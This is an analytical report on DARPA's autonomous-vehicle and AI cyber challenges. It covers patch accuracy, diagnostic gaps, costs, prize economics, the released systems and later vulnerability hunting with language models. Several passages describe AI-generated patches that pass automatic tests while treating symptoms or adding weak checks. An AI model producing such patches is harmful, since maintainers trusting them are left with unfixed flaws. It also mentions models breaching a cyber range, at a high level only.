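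Among the more accurate finalists, six of Team Atlanta's 37 counted patches failed (16 per cent), as did five of Trail of Bits' 24 (21 per cent) and none of Shellphish's 11. Zhang and colleagues note that the more accurate systems tested each patch against several crashing inputs, fuzzed the repaired program for a few minutes or had a language model review the change. They consider the finalists' failure rates of 16 to 21 per cent a substantial improvement on the simple agents' 38 to 46 per cent.

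But these percentages measure different things. The simple agents' figures cover only patches that had passed every automatic check. Under the scoring guide from AIxCC (2025), a finalist's errors also included patches that did not compile or did not stop a known crash, which software can detect, so the comparison makes the finalists look worse. But it also makes them look better, because they mostly submitted patches for flaws they had managed to trigger and could hold back patches they doubted, while the simple agents attempted all 63. Nobody has measured either effect, so the size of the finalists' advantage is unknown.

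Georgia Tech's (2026) summary of the research says that 38 to 46 per cent of "AI-generated patches" were wrong. These figures are for two agents that the researchers ran separately, but the summary's wording could easily lead readers to take them for the error rate of the competing systems.

Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeats the experiment with ten combinations of coding tool and language model, all current in February 2026. The best combinations correctly repaired about 45 of the 63 flaws, slightly more than the 43 that the seven finalists had repaired between them, although the agents were again given the crashing inputs. About 20 per cent of the best combinations' passing patches were still wrong, compared with about 40 per cent for the weakest.

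The researchers sorted the 145 wrong patches by type. Some belonged to more than one, so the counts add up to more than 145.

| Problem | Patches |
|---|---|
| Changed or broke the program's normal behaviour | 55 |
| Treated the symptom and left the cause | 38 |
| Added a check that was too weak or incomplete | 28 |
| Used an unsuitable function or type of data | 15 |
| Chose the wrong kind of protection | 15 |
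| Reviewers disagreed | 4 |

In the Log4j task, many agents incorrectly patched Log4Shell, a famous flaw. They restricted the dangerous lookup feature to certain protocols instead of disabling it altogether. If the models' training data included the published repair, it did not reliably help them.

Choosing among several agents' patches reduced the problem but did not remove it. When a language model compared the candidates and picked one, the results were usually as good as or better than the best single agent's, but using more than three candidates did not reliably improve them. Team Atlanta's researchers had to read all 630 patches by hand to learn which were right, and this took so much work that they ran each combination only once. Contest organizers who want to score repairs properly face the same difficulty, because software can produce patches much faster than experts can review them.

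### Why nobody could trace a low score to its cause

Zhang and colleagues could only offer likely explanations for several of the breakdowns because the records were incomplete. Each system consisted of many programs running at once on many machines, so a fault in one could show up much later in another. The scoring guide required systems to report certain measurements, including their use of language models, but only encouraged teams to send their ordinary logs. Teams chose what else to upload, and some sent much more than others. Carney gave Shellphish an award for "Best Telemetry", meaning the data a system sends out about its own activity.

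The organisers designed this reporting mainly to monitor and score the systems during the round. Researchers can see from it when a team stopped scoring, but often not why. If every system had reported its free disk space, for example, they could have checked whether Wireshark had filled Trail of Bits' disks. Without such records, a low score could mean that a system could not find the flaws, found them but failed to submit them, or had stopped running.

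Zhang and colleagues recommend that future organisers decide before the contest what researchers will need to know afterwards, and design the records accordingly. This would demand more of the teams, since organisers cannot diagnose a fault from data a system never sends. The records would also have to include measurements that look irrelevant while everything is working, such as memory and disk use.

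They also recommend that organisers run baseline systems. Carney's scoreboard lists only the seven finalists. If the organisers had also run standard fuzzers and a simple patching agent for the same 143 hours, readers could have seen how much each team improved on existing tools. A baseline would also help distinguish difficult tasks from faulty ones. If a simple fuzzer finds a flaw that seven advanced systems miss, the organisers should first check for problems with builds, disks or settings.

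The study has some of the same weaknesses as the contest. It did not rerun the finalists' systems, so it compares the teams on a single run of each, and nobody knows how much the scores would vary if the round were repeated. The simple tools worked under easier conditions, and one of the two patching agents came from the winning team. The experts who judged the patches had to decide what a program's developers would accept, and in the 2026 repeat they could not agree on four cases.

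## What the challenges cost and who paid

Prizes made up only 12 to 20 per cent of public spending in the three DARPA challenges with a known total. Most of the rest paid for building and running the tests and, after 2005, for helping teams develop their systems.

| Contest | Prizes | Other public spending | Known total | Prizes as a share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desert race, 2005 | $2 million | $7.8 million to run the event | $9.8 million | 20% |
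| Mock-city race, 2007 | $3.5 million | $11.5 million to run the event, $10.2 million in contracts with teams | $25.2 million | 14% |
| Cyber Grand Challenge | $6.75 million | About $50 million, with no breakdown | About $57 million | 12% |
| AI Cyber Challenge | $29.5 million | Not published | Not published | Unknown |

The 2005 figures come from DARPA's report to Congress, and the 2007 figures come from adding up the payment records DARPA has released. According to the same records, prizes were an even smaller share of the total for DARPA's Robotics Challenge, which had a budget of $91.6 million and paid its winners $3.5 million.

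For the Cyber Grand Challenge, the records list a budget of $57.1 million, close to the $55 million that *Communications of the ACM* reported. The records do not show whether this includes the prizes, but the table is based on the assumption that it does. The magazine's figure of nearly $4 million in prizes covers only the final. DARPA had already paid $750,000 to each of four teams that got through the qualifier.

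The records don't show how much the 2004 race cost. They list a $21 million budget for the "Grand Challenge" with no indication of which years it covers, and the itemised payments begin in July 2004, four months after the first race.

Neither DARPA nor the health research agency ARPA-H appears to have published a total cost for the AI Cyber Challenge. DARPA's records list only $4.7 million, which is evidently incomplete, since the semifinal prizes alone came to $14 million. ARPA-H committed $20 million to prizes and to getting the technology into use, so it may have paid for much of the prize fund. The cost to the government of preparing the software, planting the flaws and running three rehearsals is unknown.

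### What the operating money bought

Running the 2005 race cost $7.8 million, nearly four times as much as the prize. The money paid for contractors to plan and run the event, visits to teams, surveys of the route and its wildlife, communications and tracking networks, and emergency-stop equipment. It also covered setting up and clearing away the qualifying event and the race, and leasing and equipping 30 pickup trucks to follow the vehicles.

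The true cost was higher. About 100 government employees worked on the event part-time, but the only staff in DARPA's list of what the money bought were contractors. DARPA also reused equipment it had bought for the 2004 race.

The payment records also list smaller items, such as $20,000 for the Bureau of Land Management, which controlled the land, and $250,000 for SCORE International, which organises desert races. Three weeks before the start, DARPA set aside $6 million for "Grand Challenge Liability", then released the money at the end of December. This was presumably a reserve for claims if a driverless vehicle injured someone or damaged property, and a software contest on an isolated network has no comparable expense.

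The 2007 event cost about $11.5 million to run. DARPA screened fewer applicants than in 2005 and had fewer than half as many finalists, yet the operating cost per finalist rose from about $340,000 to just over $1 million. Testing vehicles in traffic required human drivers, more judges and a town-sized network of streets. Three contractors, Airborne Technologies, SRS Technologies and Strategic Analysis, received about 90 per cent of the money, but the records do not describe their work.

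### Sponsors, contracts and credits

In 2005 the teams paid for their own vehicles, usually with help from sponsors. Stanford's main supporters were Volkswagen's electronics laboratory, the venture capital firm Mohr Davidow, the software company Android and the drinks company Red Bull. Volkswagen researchers also led the work on the vehicle. Intel, Honeywell and others gave support, and several individuals gave money. DARPA's report does not put a value on any of this.

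The largest private contribution may have been unpaid work. According to DARPA, more than 1,000 people on the semi-final teams gave up much of their personal time. If the $2 million prize had been split equally among them, each would have received less than $2,000.

DARPA paid for much more of the development in 2007. Its contracts with eleven teams came to $10.7 million, or $10.2 million after it cut Raytheon's by half. That was nearly three times what it spent on the prizes. All three prize-winners had contracts, and of the six teams whose vehicles finished, only the University of Pennsylvania did not. DARPA presumably chose teams that already looked strong, so this does not show that the money produced the results.

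In the AI Cyber Challenge, Kim and colleagues list what each finalist could spend on cloud computing and language models.

| Purpose | Cloud computing | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Development | $100,000 | $150,000 |
| First exhibition round | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Second exhibition round | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| Third exhibition round | $50,000 | $30,000 |
| Scored final | $85,000 | $50,000 |
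| Total | $275,000 | $250,000 |

A finalist could use up to $525,000 in computing and model access, on top of the $2 million it had won in the semifinal. Teams could exceed their development credits for language models if they paid the difference themselves.

For the final, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each gave $50,000 in development credits for their own products to each of the seven teams, according to DARPA. Some accounts therefore give each company's contribution as $50,000 and others, such as The Record's *DARPA announces $4 million winner of AI code review competition* (2025), as $350,000. The three companies' donations totalled $1.05 million. The organisers also negotiated usage limits with Anthropic that were more than four times its standard ones, so that systems could work on many tasks at once.

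### What the finalists spent

According to Carney, the seven finalists spent $359,000 of the $945,000 available for the scored round, including $82,000 on language models. No team used up either of its budgets. Zhang and colleagues' breakdown by team adds up to slightly less than Carney's total. The last column below shows each team's spending per correct patch.

| Team | Cloud computing | Language models | Total | Points per $1,000 | Cost per correct patch |
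|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $73,900 | $29,400 | $103,300 | 3.80 | $3,300 |
| Trail of Bits | $18,500 | $21,100 | $39,600 | 5.54 | $2,100 |
| Theori | $20,300 | $11,500 | $31,800 | 6.63 | $1,600 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | $63,200 | $12,200 | $75,400 | 2.04 | $5,400 |
| Shellphish | $54,900 | $2,900 | $57,800 | 2.35 | $5,300 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | $38,700 | $1,100 | $39,800 | 2.64 | $13,300 |
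| Lacrosse | $7,100 | $600 | $7,800 | 1.25 | $7,800 |

Theori scored the most points per dollar, while Team Atlanta spent the most and won. The scoring formula did not include cost, so teams had no reason to save money that they could turn into points. The figures also reflect breakdowns that limited spending by Trail of Bits and Theori, and a bug that lost 42-b3yond-6ug most of its patches.

The scoring influenced how Team Atlanta planned its spending. The team divided its $50,000 for language models among the parts of its system, giving about a quarter to patching and just $500 to judging warnings, which earned the fewest points. It ended up spending only $29,400.

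Systems in the final had an average budget of about $2,500 per task. In the semifinal they had $100 for each challenge, according to SIGNAL Media. Zhang and colleagues say that the organisers did not want a shortage of resources to limit what teams tried. They also suggest adding a track with small budgets in future, because individual developers need tools that run cheaply on one machine.

### The claim of $152 per task

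When DARPA announced the results, it put the average cost per "competition task" at about $152. It compared this with bug bounties, the rewards of hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

In Carney's slides, the $152 is the cost of each "task success", meaning a proof of vulnerability, a patch, a verdict on a warning or a bundle. One system could therefore score four successes on a single flaw. The figure cannot be the cost of a task in the contest's usual sense, which is one scan of one project. Seven teams received 53 tasks each, so $359,000 works out at about $970 per team per task.

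Even this definition is hard to reconcile with the results. At $152 each, $359,000 would pay for about 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues list 590 counted submissions, excluding duplicates, and their accuracy rates imply that about 430 were correct. Duplicates may explain the difference. If DARPA counted them, Lacrosse's 1,200 proofs of a single flaw would make up about half of all the successes. DARPA has not explained the calculation, so this is a guess.

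| Way of counting | Number | Share of the $359,000 for each |
|---|---|---|
| Successes implied by DARPA's figure | 2,360 | $152 |
| Correct submissions, without duplicates | About 430 | $830 |
| Different flaws found, planted or real | 79 | $4,500 |
| Different planted flaws found | 54 | $6,600 |
| Different planted flaws patched | 43 | $8,300 |

A bug bounty normally pays once for each new flaw, so the cost per different flaw, $6,600, is a fairer comparison than $152. But $6,600 is too high an estimate for a single system, because it includes the cost of seven systems searching the same code. The six highest-scoring teams each spent between about $900 and $2,700 per flaw they proved.

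None of these figures include the cost of developing the systems. Adding the $29.5 million in prizes would raise the cost to about $550,000 per planted flaw found, but that figure would be right only if nobody ever used the systems again.

They also leave out the cost of checking the patches. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, which supplied the crashing inputs, Claude Code's model fees came to $119.53, or less than $4 for each of the 33 flaws it repaired correctly. But experts spent a working week establishing which patches were correct. A week of an expert's time costs far more than $120, so a low price per patch is a poor guide to the cost of a patch that a maintainer can trust.

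### Paying for results

DARPA's accounts only partly support the usual economic argument for inducement prizes, that the sponsor pays only for success. DARPA kept its $1 million prize in 2004 but still had to pay for the race, and in later contests the prizes were a fifth or less of the known costs. A sponsor that builds an expensive test must pay for it whether or not anyone passes.

The AI Cyber Challenge also paid much of its prize money early. According to DARPA's *AIxCC* page, $7 million of the $29.5 million was for small businesses in the initial, concept-paper phase. Another $14 million went to the semifinal winners, so only $8.5 million depended on the final. Early payments allowed teams to compete even if they could not have afforded two years of unpaid development, but they moved some of the risk back to the government.

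When entrants bear the risk, the prize alone rarely justifies it. In 2005, one $2 million prize drew 195 applicants, or about $10,000 per applicant. Fitting a car with lasers, radar and computers cost much more than that. Most teams must have had other reasons to enter, such as publicity, research or enjoyment.

Historical evidence also suggests that money is not the main attraction. In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) studied the Royal Agricultural Society of England's competitions from 1839 to 1939. Prizes greatly increased the number of entries and were associated with better patents in the same fields, and medals had more effect than cash. The effect on patents was clearest when the society chose prize categories by a fixed rotation, which matters because a sponsor that picks fashionable subjects may get credit for progress that would have happened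 anyway.

DARPA took up driverless vehicles and language models when other organisations were already investing in them, rather than choosing its subjects by rotation. The prizes therefore cannot explain all the progress between one contest and the next. A century of farm machinery shows is also only loosely comparable to three series of government contests.

*Grand Innovation Prizes* (Murray, Stern and colleagues, 2012) examined a more similar case, the $10 million Progressive Automotive X Prize for highly efficient cars. It compared what the organisers and teams did with economic theory and policy advice, and found three main differences. Defining the winning result was more complicated than theory assumed. The incentives for entrants did not match the standard account, particularly on patents. Both theory and policy had also neglected the work of governing the contest. DARPA had similar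 trouble with its 2016 scoring formula and its 2024 patching rules.

Bearing the risk can also make entrants cautious. Zhang and colleagues report that two AI Cyber Challenge finalists trained open-source language models and only one used its model in the final. Training was expensive and might not have worked, whereas commercial models were more predictable. A research grant could have paid for the training even if it failed.

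Prizes also lead several teams to do the same work. The seven finalists submitted about 200 valid proofs for at most 79 different flaws, so they found each flaw between two and three times on average. Much of this is waste if the sponsor only wants the flaws repaired, but it is unavoidable if the sponsor wants to compare the systems, because their scores are comparable only if they have all attempted the same tasks.

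## What the three series left behind

The driving challenges left trained engineers, published methods and a new sensor, but no test that anyone could run again. The Cyber Grand Challenge left almost its entire test. The AI Cyber Challenge left the code of all seven finalists, though outsiders could not easily run most of it.

| | Driving, 2004 to 2007 | Cyber Grand Challenge | AI Cyber Challenge |
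|---|---|---|---|
| Testbed | Temporary courses | 250 programs and their operating system, free to download | Test projects reused in a new benchmark, full data still unreleased in spring 2026 |
| Scoring infrastructure | Stop equipment reused once | Tests, tools and scores archived | Contest server and scoring software public |
| Systems | Kept by the teams, with some technology moved to military trucks | One sold as a product, one published | All seven published, two still active in 2026 |
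| People | Leaders of several self-driving car companies | Competitors who came back for the next contest | Teams still finding flaws in 2026 |

### Engineers, papers and a laser sensor

DARPA laid out each driving course for a single event, on public desert, at a working speedway or on a disused air base. Some later test facilities had permanent operators, but none of these courses did, so engineers today cannot run a new vehicle on the 2005 course and compare its time with Stanley's. The radio stop equipment from 2004 was used again in 2005.

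DARPA required every team in 2005 to submit a paper on its vehicle's design, sensors, computers and testing, and published all the papers, according to its report to Congress. Stanford's paper describes the five laser range finders, camera and radar on Stanley's roof, and the software that turned their data into a map of drivable ground. DARPA concluded that every vehicle in the race had been mechanically capable of finishing, and that the race was largely a contest of software. The papers explained how that software worked, but readers who wanted to use it had to write their own version.

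After 2007, MIT's team published sensor logs from its vehicle, Talos, for other researchers to use. The team also released LCM, a software library it had written to pass messages between the vehicle's programs, and other robotics groups adopted the library.

The most influential piece of hardware came from a vehicle that finished twelfth in 2005. Team DAD, from Morgan Hill, California, had built its own lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Its rotating unit carried 64 sensors and covered every direction, whereas Stanley's lasers all pointed forward, and it updated its picture fast enough for a moving vehicle. DARPA reported in 2006 that the team was looking for military customers.

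The team's founders, the brothers David and Bruce Hall, ran a loudspeaker company called Velodyne, and they found their first important market for lidar among the other competitors. Five of the six vehicles that finished in 2007 carried a Velodyne lidar, and so did Google's early self-driving cars. Nobody could have predicted this from the 2005 results, because DARPA scored whole vehicles and the team's vehicle, despite its excellent sensor, covered only 26 miles.

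Some technology went directly to the military. Oshkosh, the truck maker behind TerraMax, adapted its system for a cargo truck with a 16.5-ton payload and demonstrated it to the Army in January 2006, three months after the race. In its 2014 retrospective, DARPA cited work on driverless vehicles for the Marine Corps by Oshkosh and by TORC Robotics, a participant in the 2007 race. These vehicles were still in development in 2014, and Congress had wanted a third of ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015.

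The races had a more visible effect on careers. Google started its self-driving car project in 2009 under Sebastian Thrun, who had led Stanford's team. He recruited Chris Urmson, the technical leader of Carnegie Mellon's winning team in 2007, and Mike Montemerlo and Dmitri Dolgov, who had worked on Stanford's car, Junior. Urmson later ran the project and then co-founded Aurora, which develops driverless lorries. Dolgov became co-chief executive of Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project.

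It is hard to say how much of the driverless-vehicle industry exists because of DARPA's races. DARPA told Congress that people new to the agency had sent it numerous proposals since the 2005 race, and that applicants to engineering schools were citing the event, but it gave no counts. Many of the leading competitors were already roboticists, and in 1995 a Carnegie Mellon vehicle had steered itself for most of a journey across the United States. Google also had money, maps and computing power that had not come from DARPA. By 2007 DARPA was funding many teams through contracts, so even a clear effect of that year's event could not be attributed to the prize alone.

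The most plausible effect of the races is that the industry started sooner. They brought a sensor maker and several of the industry's future leaders together on one problem some years before a large company was ready to pay them to work on it. Any figure for how much later the industry would have started without them is a guess.

### A complete archive of an artificial test

The Cyber Grand Challenge was much easier to preserve because everything in it was software. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus* contains 250 programs, more than the 213 that DARPA used in the qualifier and final, so it presumably includes practice material. Each program comes with its source code, a compiled version, tests of its normal functions and at least one input that triggers its planted flaw. For the programs used in the final, the corpus also includes estimates of how hard each flaw would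 be to find, prove and repair.

The archive also holds every patched program, network filter and proof of vulnerability that competitors produced in the final, with a step-by-step record of each successful attack. Replay software listed in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's archive can reconstruct a round and show how a particular attack behaved against a particular patch and filter. DARPA published the modified Linux system, testing tools and documentation in 26 public code repositories. MIT Lincoln Laboratory says the material is free for research or for holding similar events. Outsiders can still use these records to work out that an idle system would have finished third. DARPA could publish all this because attacks on the contest's programs were useless against real computers.

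Few people wanted to install DECREE, a special operating system, just to test a security tool. Shortly before the final, the security company Trail of Bits adapted the programs to run on Windows, macOS and Linux. It replaced DECREE's seven system calls with their ordinary equivalents and changed as little else as possible. Trail of Bits' *Your tool works better than mine?* proposes the collection as a standard benchmark, like the shared tests that had sped up progress in machine learning. The programs were complete games, image processors and content management systems, whereas earlier collections often consisted of short snippets of faulty code. They also came with tests that could show when a patch broke something.

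Trail of Bits also argued that researchers could be highly confident they knew all the flaws in the programs, so they could count the flaws a tool missed as well as those it found. The final weakened that argument a few days later, when machines exploited several flaws that nobody had planted. The planted flaws still gave researchers a fixed list to score against, but a tool that reported a flaw not on the list was not necessarily wrong.

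Researchers from Team Shellphish used 126 of the programs to test Driller, a tool that switches from fuzzing to a slower, more exact analysis when the fuzzer gets stuck. Driller crashed 77 of the programs, compared with 68 for fuzzing alone. The comparison is informative because both methods were tested on the same programs under the same conditions, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary software, which is larger and isn't designed as a puzzle. Kim and colleagues later called the whole contest a proof of concept on a "contrived computer architecture".

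The programs, their flaws and the correct patches have been public for about ten years, so they are probably in the training data of language models. A model that repairs one of the programs may be reproducing the published patch. The archive is still useful for studying how the contest worked and for comparing tools that do not learn from public text.

ForAllSecure developed Mayhem into a commercial testing product, and Team Shellphish published the code of Mechanical Phish. Participants stayed active in the field longer than most of the code stayed in use. Shellphish and Trail of Bits returned for the AI Cyber Challenge and reached its final. So did Tyler Nighswander, who said on DARPA's podcast that he had been on the winning team in 2016 and was now with Theori. Three of the seven finalists in 2025 thus had direct links to the earlier contest, which suggests that it helped build the lasting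 community DARPA had hoped for.

### Seven published systems that few people could run

For the AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA made open-source release a condition of both entering the final and receiving prize money, according to a message an employee of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) posted to the Openwall (2024) security mailing list. Four of the seven finalists published their systems on the day DARPA announced the results, and all seven had done so by late September 2025.

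In *OSS-CRS*, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the published code of all seven systems and judged them "largely unusable outside their original teams" more than half a year after the final.

One result was duplicated infrastructure. Every system needed the same supporting services, including a gateway to language models, a spending limit, and somewhere to rebuild a program and test a patch, and each team built its own. Five of the seven teams used the same open-source gateway, but each wrote its own code on top of it to track costs and choose models. When a model provider or cloud company changes its service, each team has to update its own version, and teams that have moved on to other work may never do it.

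The systems also depended on the contest's cloud computing environment, which closed after the final. Atlantis, Team Atlanta's winning system, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of cloud storage, and it used Microsoft's Azure service to add and remove machines as it ran. Anyone who downloaded its code would have had to recreate that environment before using it to analyse a program.

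Finally, the systems were hard to take apart. If one team had the best fuzzer and another the best patching agent, a researcher who wanted to combine them had to rebuild one inside the other. The lack of separable parts also meant that nobody could test afterwards which techniques had earned the points, because DARPA had scored complete systems.

Chin and colleagues' comparison shows how much the seven systems differed. The number of container images gives a rough idea of a system's complexity, because each image packages a program with everything it needs to run.

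| System | Team | Container images | Can it run on one machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Team Atlanta | 9 or more | No |
| Buttercup | Trail of Bits | 14 or more | Yes, in a standalone version |
| RoboDuck | Theori | 1 | Yes, in a standalone version |
| FuzzingBrain | All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 4 | Yes, in a standalone version |
| Artiphishell | Shellphish | 53 | Partly, with an installation guide |
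| BugBuster | 42-b3yond-6ug | 16 | No |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | 3 or more | No |

By this account, three of the seven systems had versions that an outsider could run locally, so "largely unusable" was too sweeping. On the day of the results, Trail of Bits' *Buttercup is now open-source!* (2025) announced a version that worked on an ordinary laptop, with model costs suited to a single project. In the version of their study that they presented in August, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), who had built a remedy for the problem they described, softened the claim to "the majority" of the systems.

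Maintenance has been a more general weakness. According to slides by Chin (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, owners had archived two of the seven systems, three showed no activity, and two were still active. DARPA's condition secured the code's release but evidently did not keep people working on it.

### Moving the winner to a single computer

Chin and colleagues' remedy, also called OSS-CRS, is a common platform that runs different cyber reasoning systems and provides shared services once for all of them. Each system gets a fixed share of processor time and memory and a spending limit for language models, and the platform blocks requests that would exceed that limit. Systems exchange crashing inputs and patches through a shared folder, so one team's fuzzer can supply inputs to another team's patching agent. The platform accepts projects in the format of OSS-Fuzz, Google's testing service, which gives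 it more than 1,000 possible targets.

To test the idea, the researchers moved the three bug-finding parts of Atlantis onto the platform, which took about three, four and one person-days. They left out some secondary components, including one that had contributed only 1.7 per cent of Atlantis's results in the contest, and kept the main analysis almost unchanged. The short time suggests that the system's methods had never depended on the contest's cloud. Developers new to Atlantis might take longer, since the researchers included people who had built it.

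They then ran the system on eight open-source projects, ranging from 3,000 to 1.96 million lines of code. Each project got 24 hours, 16 processor cores and $50 for language models. In the 2025 final, Team Atlanta spent an average of about $555 per task on language models alone.

The March 2026 preprint reports ten previously unknown bugs in the eight projects, three of them of high severity. Maintainers had fixed three of the ten, confirmed one, and not yet responded to the other six. The August version reports seven bugs in six projects, one of high severity. Neither version explains the change, but maintainers may have rejected or downgraded some of the reports still open in March, so the later figures are safer to use.

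Even seven bugs show that the winning system could do useful work on one computer at low cost. Some of the projects had been fuzzed for years, so ordinary testing had missed the bugs found there. But others had only recently joined OSS-Fuzz, and the preprint does not compare Atlantis with a plain fuzzer run on the same machine for 24 hours. The researchers could easily have made that comparison, because they had already put a plain fuzzer on the platform as a baseline. Without it, nobody can tell how many of the bugs could be found only with something Team Atlanta had invented.

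Diecks (2026), in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*, announced in April that OpenSSF, part of the Linux Foundation, had accepted OSS-CRS as a project. By August the researchers had moved components from every finalist's system onto the platform. This makes the techniques easier to separate, but the researchers have yet to publish an experiment showing which ones work best.

### Paying for flaws in real software

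Alongside the results in August 2025, DARPA and ARPA-H announced another $1.4 million for finalists who used their systems on real software important to infrastructure. Each team could earn up to $200,000. DARPA reviewed the teams' proposals and followed how they dealt with the software's maintainers. When the programme ended in March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database programs SQLite and Redis. DARPA paid out $830,000.

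That is an average of exactly $10,000 per vulnerability. Cybersecurity Dive describes $10,000 as the most a team could earn per project, which is hard to reconcile with the total unless several teams were paid for work on the same projects. DARPA's director had spoken only of payments in steps of $10,000. Either way, the average was far above the $152 that DARPA had quoted for a successful task in the final. The $152 was a computing bill, so the $10,000 reward is a better indication of what the government was willing to pay for a real flaw.

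The follow-on awards tested how teams dealt with maintainers, who might disagree that a crash mattered. The final could not test this, because a system scored there if its input crashed a program.

Before anyone reported the real flaws found in the final, the security firm Ada Logics tried to reproduce 27 candidates, Woeste writes in *Hack to the Future*. It reproduced all 27, more than either DARPA or Zhang and colleagues had counted, but some were not security problems by the projects' own standards. The maintainers of POI, for example, warn users to expect any type of error when the library processes a document, so they don't need to fix a flaw that only causes an error. OSS-Fuzz had already found one of the others. Woeste, who works for the organisation that coordinated the reports, suggests that future systems should check a project's documentation before reporting anything.

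Several teams have continued to look for flaws, and their totals probably overlap with the 83.

| Team | Flaws found since the final | Where | Response from maintainers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 62 | 26 projects | 43 confirmed, 36 patched |
| Team Atlanta, using OSS-CRS | 25 | 16 projects | 9 fixed, 8 more confirmed |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 22 | 12 in and around the Linux kernel, 10 elsewhere | Not given |

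The first row matches FuzzingBrain's own tally, and the others come from Woeste. Maintainers confirmed these findings, so the figures are stronger evidence of usefulness than the contest scores. But the teams chose their own targets, and the sources don't include how many reports maintainers rejected or how much human work went into each one.

Not all the later results came from the systems that DARPA tested. Teams had to adapt those systems to find natural flaws instead of planted ones, accept a wider range of inputs and write reports that people could read. Medical devices usually come without source code, so for a project on them with the Department of Health and Human Services, Trail of Bits built an entirely new system and carried over mostly experience.

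Operators of critical infrastructure, the users DARPA most wanted to reach, have been slow to take part. Nighswander told Cybersecurity Dive that Theori, which sells a version of its system as Xint, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some did not understand how the technology would work in their environment, some thought their own security staff were sufficient, and others could not get permission. Infrastructure companies that do not take part may still benefit, because their products often contain the open-source software that the teams are repairing.

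### Test material that DARPA could not release at once

DARPA planned to publish the test material as well as the systems. In August 2025 it promised to release the contest's framework, test projects and activity records "in the coming weeks". A slide in its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* scheduled the release for October, once maintainers had been told about the real flaws.

AIxCC's *Open Source Archive* offers the server software from the final, the program that turned the contest logs into scores, and a tool for exploring the test projects and their flaws. In March 2026, AIxCC's *Data Explorer* still carried a "coming soon" notice for the data from the final, and the organisers explained that they were processing disclosures. When Zhang and colleagues revised their study later that spring, they were still waiting for DARPA to release the data they had used. Outsiders could therefore read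 the scoring software but not run it on the original records to check the results.

The delay follows from DARPA's decision to use real software. A full record of the systems' submissions would include working attacks on programs that people use, and some of the flaws they exploit had not been repaired. The 2016 competition used invented programs, so publishing attacks on them posed no such danger. Organisers who want a realistic test should expect to wait before they can publish a full record, and to budget for people to handle reports of the flaws in the meantime.

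Others have begun to reuse the test. Chin's slides describe CRSBench, a benchmark for cyber reasoning systems built from the contest's problems and Team Atlanta's own test cases. CSAW's *Cyber Reasoning Challenge* (2026) is a contest for university students, with three prizes totaling $1,000. It runs on evaluation software from Team Atlanta, so entrants do not have to build their own.

The student contest also changes some of the rules that caused trouble in 2025. A proof of vulnerability must crash the faulty program but not the corrected one, and the crash must be the one the organisers intended. Teams have to freeze their code before the qualifying round, and the organisers rerun it as an audit. The organisers also supply two working baseline systems, built on the general coding agents Codex and Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues had recommended baselines of this kind.

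Once the test projects are public, however, later models may learn the answers, as they may have done with the programs of 2016. For their own experiments on the planted flaws, Zhang and colleagues picked a model whose training data ended in October 2024, so that it could not have seen them. The scoring software does not have this problem, so a future organiser could keep it and pay only for new flaws.

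### Stronger models and a shortage of repairs

General-purpose models have improved a great deal since the final. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported in December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult cyber range yet built by the UK's AI Security Institute. A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks, so this tested breaking in, not repairing code. Repair has improved too. By February 2026, the best general coding agents, given a crashing input for each flaw, could correctly repair slightly more of the planted flaws than all seven finalists combined.

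This makes the elaborate designs of 2025 less valuable as products. Much of the finalists' engineering compensated for weaknesses in the models available then, and Zhang and colleagues expect stronger models to allow simpler systems. They also argue that models still invent facts and give different answers to the same question, so systems benefit from tools, such as fuzzers, that check a model's conclusions by running the program.

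The finalists' systems relied on commercial models, so they were never really an alternative to them. About 94 per cent of what the teams spent on language models in the final went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Trent Brunson of Trail of Bits, which makes one of the open-source systems, told Cybersecurity Dive that companies might spend $50,000 to $75,000 searching their code with Claude and find little of importance, whereas the open-source systems are far cheaper. Users of those systems still have to pay for access to a model, but the systems limit spending on each search and discard findings that they cannot reproduce. On OSS-CRS, an operator can also switch to a newer model by changing a settings file, so advances in general models improve these systems as well as competing with them.

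Dealing with flaws has meanwhile become more of a bottleneck than finding them. Chin and colleagues note that the curl project closed its bug bounty after AI-written reports overwhelmed its reviewers. The maintainers of FFmpeg, a widely used video library, criticised Google for sending them valid bug reports without patches. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. The US government has started Gold Eagle, a coordination programme for AI-found flaws. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the programme's promises were overblown but agreed it could help organisations decide what to patch first.

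DARPA anticipated this shortage and favoured patches in its scoring, so the finalists built systems that deliver a reproducible crash with a tested patch. A maintainer can deal with such a report much faster than with an unproved warning. Even so, by the teams' own figures, 26 of the 62 flaws that FuzzingBrain reported were still unpatched, as were 16 of Team Atlanta's 25.

Patches from better models still need checking. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws in real software, starting in May 2026. They counted a patch as successful only if it closed every known route of attack and did not wrongly change how the program behaved. Both models had a low success rate. Their patches often closed only some of the routes, or added a check that passed the tests but left the cause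 in place. The six flaws were a small sample, chosen to be complex, and OpenAI has since released the GPT-6 models. But experts found the same kinds of errors in patches for DARPA's planted flaws, and those patches had also passed automatic tests.

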